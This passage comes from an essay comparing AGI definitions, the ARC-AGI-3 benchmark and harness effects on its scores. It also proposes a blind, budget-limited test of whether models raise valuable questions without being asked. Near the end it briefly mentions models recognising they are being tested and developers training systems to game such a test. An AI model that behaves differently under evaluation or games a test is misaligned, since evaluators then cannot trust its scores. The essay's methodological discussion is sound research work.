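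Two imaginary systems show how these definitions differ. One is an oracle that answers questions as well as educated adults do in every subject. The other is an agent that does most jobs better than people, but only when somebody assigns them. The verdicts below follow from the wording of the definitions, whose authors haven't published verdicts on these systems.

| Definition | Is the oracle an AGI? | Is the agent an AGI? |
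|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Probably not, because it isn't autonomous | Yes |
| Morris and colleagues | Yes, at the competent level | Yes |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Yes, if it can also see, hear and remember | Yes, if it passes the same tests |
| Bennett | No | No, if it has no motives of its own |
| ARC Prize Foundation | Only if it can also learn new skills by acting | Yes, if it learns as efficiently as people do |

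Even Bennett's definition is weaker than the strong form, because no human scientist works in every field. A third system that had brilliant unprompted ideas in chemistry but no other abilities would fail all five definitions because it lacks breadth.

Most proposed tests of AGI give initiative no more weight than the definitions do. The AGI Society collected many of them to compare with Astra's results. In the Coffee Test, a robot has to enter an unfamiliar house and make coffee. In the Robot Student Test, a machine has to enrol at a university and earn a degree. Nils Nilsson's employment test requires a machine to do the jobs people are paid to do. All three start with an assigned task. For Turing's test and the Lovelace Test, the society's table lists only evidence from earlier GPT models. The scores it relays from OpenAI are uneven, with 97.6% on the hardest tier of a mathematics test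 and 72.6% on a computer-use test.

The society's list also includes ten tasks from Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of language models, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher. They say that completing eight of them would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. Three of the ten are a Pulitzer-calibre book, an Oscar-calibre screenplay and a Nobel-calibre discovery, each with little or no human involvement. A system that completes eight tasks must therefore complete at least one of these three, which almost no human could do. But someone could still ask the system for the screenplay, so passing would not require unprompted insight.

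### A game without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, goes further than most tests because nobody tells the system what it is supposed to achieve. It consists of small computer games that work like this:

- The system sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours.
- On each turn it takes one action, which can be pressing one of a few keys, clicking on a cell or undoing the last move. The game waits until it does.
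- The game gives no instructions, and the designers leave out words, numbers and familiar symbols such as keys or flowers.
- A level ends when the player meets its hidden win condition. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

The first level is easy enough that random play sometimes wins it. To make sure the other levels require more than luck, the designers ran random players on them for up to a million steps and required that none of them win.

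The score depends on how many actions a system takes compared with people who are also seeing the game for the first time. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and used the median number of actions among those who finished each level as the baseline. A system that tries everything until something works therefore scores badly. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking does not lower the score.

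When the test came out, the best AI systems scored below 1%. ARC Prize's results table shows OpenAI's GPT-5.6 at 7.8% in early July, Claude Opus 5 at 30.2% later that month, and GPT-6 Astra at almost 100% in September. Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels. It invented a shorthand to keep track of the games, such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which means that on turn 5 the player is at position (24,20), carrying nothing and facing west.

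Scores still depend heavily on the harness. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The provider adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports recent scores under both, which can be set beside Astra's from September:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
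|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |

The last figure comes from ARC Prize's results table, which doesn't name the harness, but the table's other scores match those for the adapter.

OpenAI had complained about the standard harness before Astra came out. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels when its reasoning was preserved. This seems the fairer comparison with people, who don't forget their reasoning after every move. ARC Prize replies that a future AGI should manage with the standard harness too, and that a shared setup lets companies be compared like for like. It now reports scores from both setups.

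### Exploring is not the same as having an idea nobody asked for

*ARC-AGI-3* lists goal-setting among the abilities it tests and describes it as deciding what to aim for without explicit instructions. In practice, the player has to work out a goal that the game's designer has already chosen. This takes skill, and an AI system that could only follow instructions would fail. But the player doesn't have to decide whether the goal is worth pursuing, and can't succeed by choosing a different one.

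The test also gives the system a good deal of prompting. The harness prompts the system for every move, and a grid with a few working controls strongly suggests a winnable game. The designer already knew the solution, though it may be new to the player. By design, the games exclude language and acquired knowledge, so they can't show whether a system has ideas in law or biology.

In all these respects, ARC-AGI-3 is more like the sleep experiments with a planted rule than the island where agents discovered the jumping throw, which the researchers hadn't known about. The designers could turn one of its games into a test of initiative by removing the win condition and watching what the system did, but they would then need another way to score it.

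ARC Prize said before Astra's success that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, and it describes the games as closed-ended. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) agreed that the result was impressive but not proof, and expected "loads of problems" with open-ended, real-world tasks. According to Faisal, the organisers think 2026 showed that AI can work exhaustively through open problems once somebody has formalised them. Their next test, ARC-AGI-4, is due in early 2027 and will focus on tasks that require new ideas.

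### Designing a test of unprompted insight

A test of unprompted insight would need to leave a system without a task, as the idle-agent experiments did, but with much better preparation and stricter scoring. It could run like this:

1. Researchers choose ten fields and start ten copies of one model in each. For four weeks, every copy works on open problems from specialists and keeps notes. It also receives a large set of data collected after the model's training ended.
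2. For the next four weeks, the copies have no task. The harness keeps them running with a fixed message that names no topic. Among their tools is an address to which they can send a note for a specialist to read.
3. Ten human specialists in each field get the same four weeks of problems and the same data, then four paid weeks with no assignment and the same address.
4. A further ten copies per field go through the same preparation, but then receive an explicit request to find a valuable question that nobody has asked.
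5. Three other specialists read each note without knowing who or what wrote it. The note counts as a hit if at least two of them would spend a month pursuing it and nobody can find an earlier version.
6. Over the following year, researchers pursue a random sample of the notes, including some that the judges rejected, and other specialists assess the results blind.

Fixing the test's running time in advance prevents the researchers from stopping right after a lucky hit or continuing until they get one. The test also has to be long. Without hourly resets, some of the Claude agents on the simulated island fell into idle loops after a few hours, which a one-hour test would have missed.

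The test needs a limit on computing budget, because a system could otherwise succeed by trying millions of random combinations or running thousands of helpers. The budget should cover every helper a copy of the system starts, and might equal the cost of employing a specialist for the same period. A second round with ten times the budget would show whether more money leads to more hits or only more notes.

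The test needs a human comparison group, because otherwise nobody would know whether three hits from a hundred copies was a good result. Hits also have to be common enough that some of the specialists in that group would have them. If a hit meant a discovery that one specialist in a thousand makes, 100 specialists would be expected to produce 0.1 of them, and both groups would probably score zero. When *n* independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence, so a hundred copies with no hits would be compatible with a rate of 3%. That would be a clear failure if 25% of specialists had hits, but if only 0.1% did, it wouldn't show whether the copies were worse. This is why a hit only has to be a note worth a month's work, not a breakthrough.

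Some specialists may dislike AI ideas and others may be too impressed by them, so the judging should be blind. An editor should first put all the notes into the same style, because judges might otherwise recognise the model's prose. The judges have to be human, since Epoch AI found that models prefer their own work. Three judges may still be too few, given how little the reviewers of research ideas agreed in the 2024 experiment at Stanford. The sixth step therefore matters more than the judges' first impressions.

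**Checks for earlier work** guard against ideas that the model remembers from its training. A literature search would catch some of them, but the dispute over Anthropic's enzyme search showed that several experts can know about something without having published it, so the checkers should also ask people in the field in confidence. Models can also use information that isn't in their prompts. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Gemini 3, while solving an earlier ARC puzzle, used the test's own code numbers for colours, although the prompt hadn't mentioned the test or the code. The new data in the first step helps prevent this, because a model can't have been trained on reports of a pattern in measurements that didn't exist yet.

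The published results should include every note and every copy that sent nothing. Suppose one system sends two notes with one hit, and another sends 500 with three. The second has more hits, but somebody had to read 497 bad notes to find them. An announcement that showed only one hit from each system would make them look equally impressive. People have bad ideas too, as Simonton's equal-odds rule suggests, so misses shouldn't disqualify a machine. It is fairer to compare people and machines on their hits per note and the work each hit took.

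The copies that receive an explicit request help explain a failure. If they find good questions and the copies without a task don't, the model has the ability but doesn't use it unprompted. If both groups do badly, the missing prompt isn't the main problem. If the copies without a task match the specialists in all ten fields, the model meets the "any field" version of the requirement, at least for those ten.

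### Problems the test would not solve

Providing an address for sending notes to specialists hints that notes are wanted. Leaving it out would make success almost impossible to detect, because researchers would have to search each copy's files for ideas and would choose the ones they liked. The specialists would get the same hint, which makes the comparison fairer, but neither group would be completely unprompted. Models may also recognise that they are being tested. Researchers could instead study agents already working in companies, with their owners' consent, and record what they raise without being asked, but that study would have no matched human group.

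It would also be hard to establish where the specialists' ideas came from. An agent leaves a log, but a person may not remember that a colleague's remark the week before prompted an idea. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) offers a partial model by recording people thinking aloud as they worked out the rules and goals of ARC-AGI-3 games. This is practical for a short game, but asking someone to narrate four weeks of ordinary life would change what they thought about.

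A hundred copies of one model may all find the same pattern, so they aren't a hundred independent attempts either. Researchers should count duplicate ideas once and treat the statistics above as optimistic.

The value of an unusual question can take much longer than a year to become clear. Ishino's repeats would probably have failed the sixth step, since biologists needed about twenty years to show what they were for. The test would therefore favour questions with quick answers, whether people or machines asked them.

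The number of fields is partly arbitrary. A model that is good at mathematics gets two successes instead of one if number theory and geometry count as separate fields. Researchers could fix the list in advance and include subjects with very different methods, such as history, law and materials science, but no list would cover "every field".

Finally, developers would train for the test. They could run thousands of practice months and reward every note that specialists liked, until the system learned to write one whenever its task list was empty. It is debatable whether this would spoil the result, because a doctoral programme trains people in a similar way. Keeping some fields secret until the test began would at least show whether the habit carried over to fields the system hadn't practised in.
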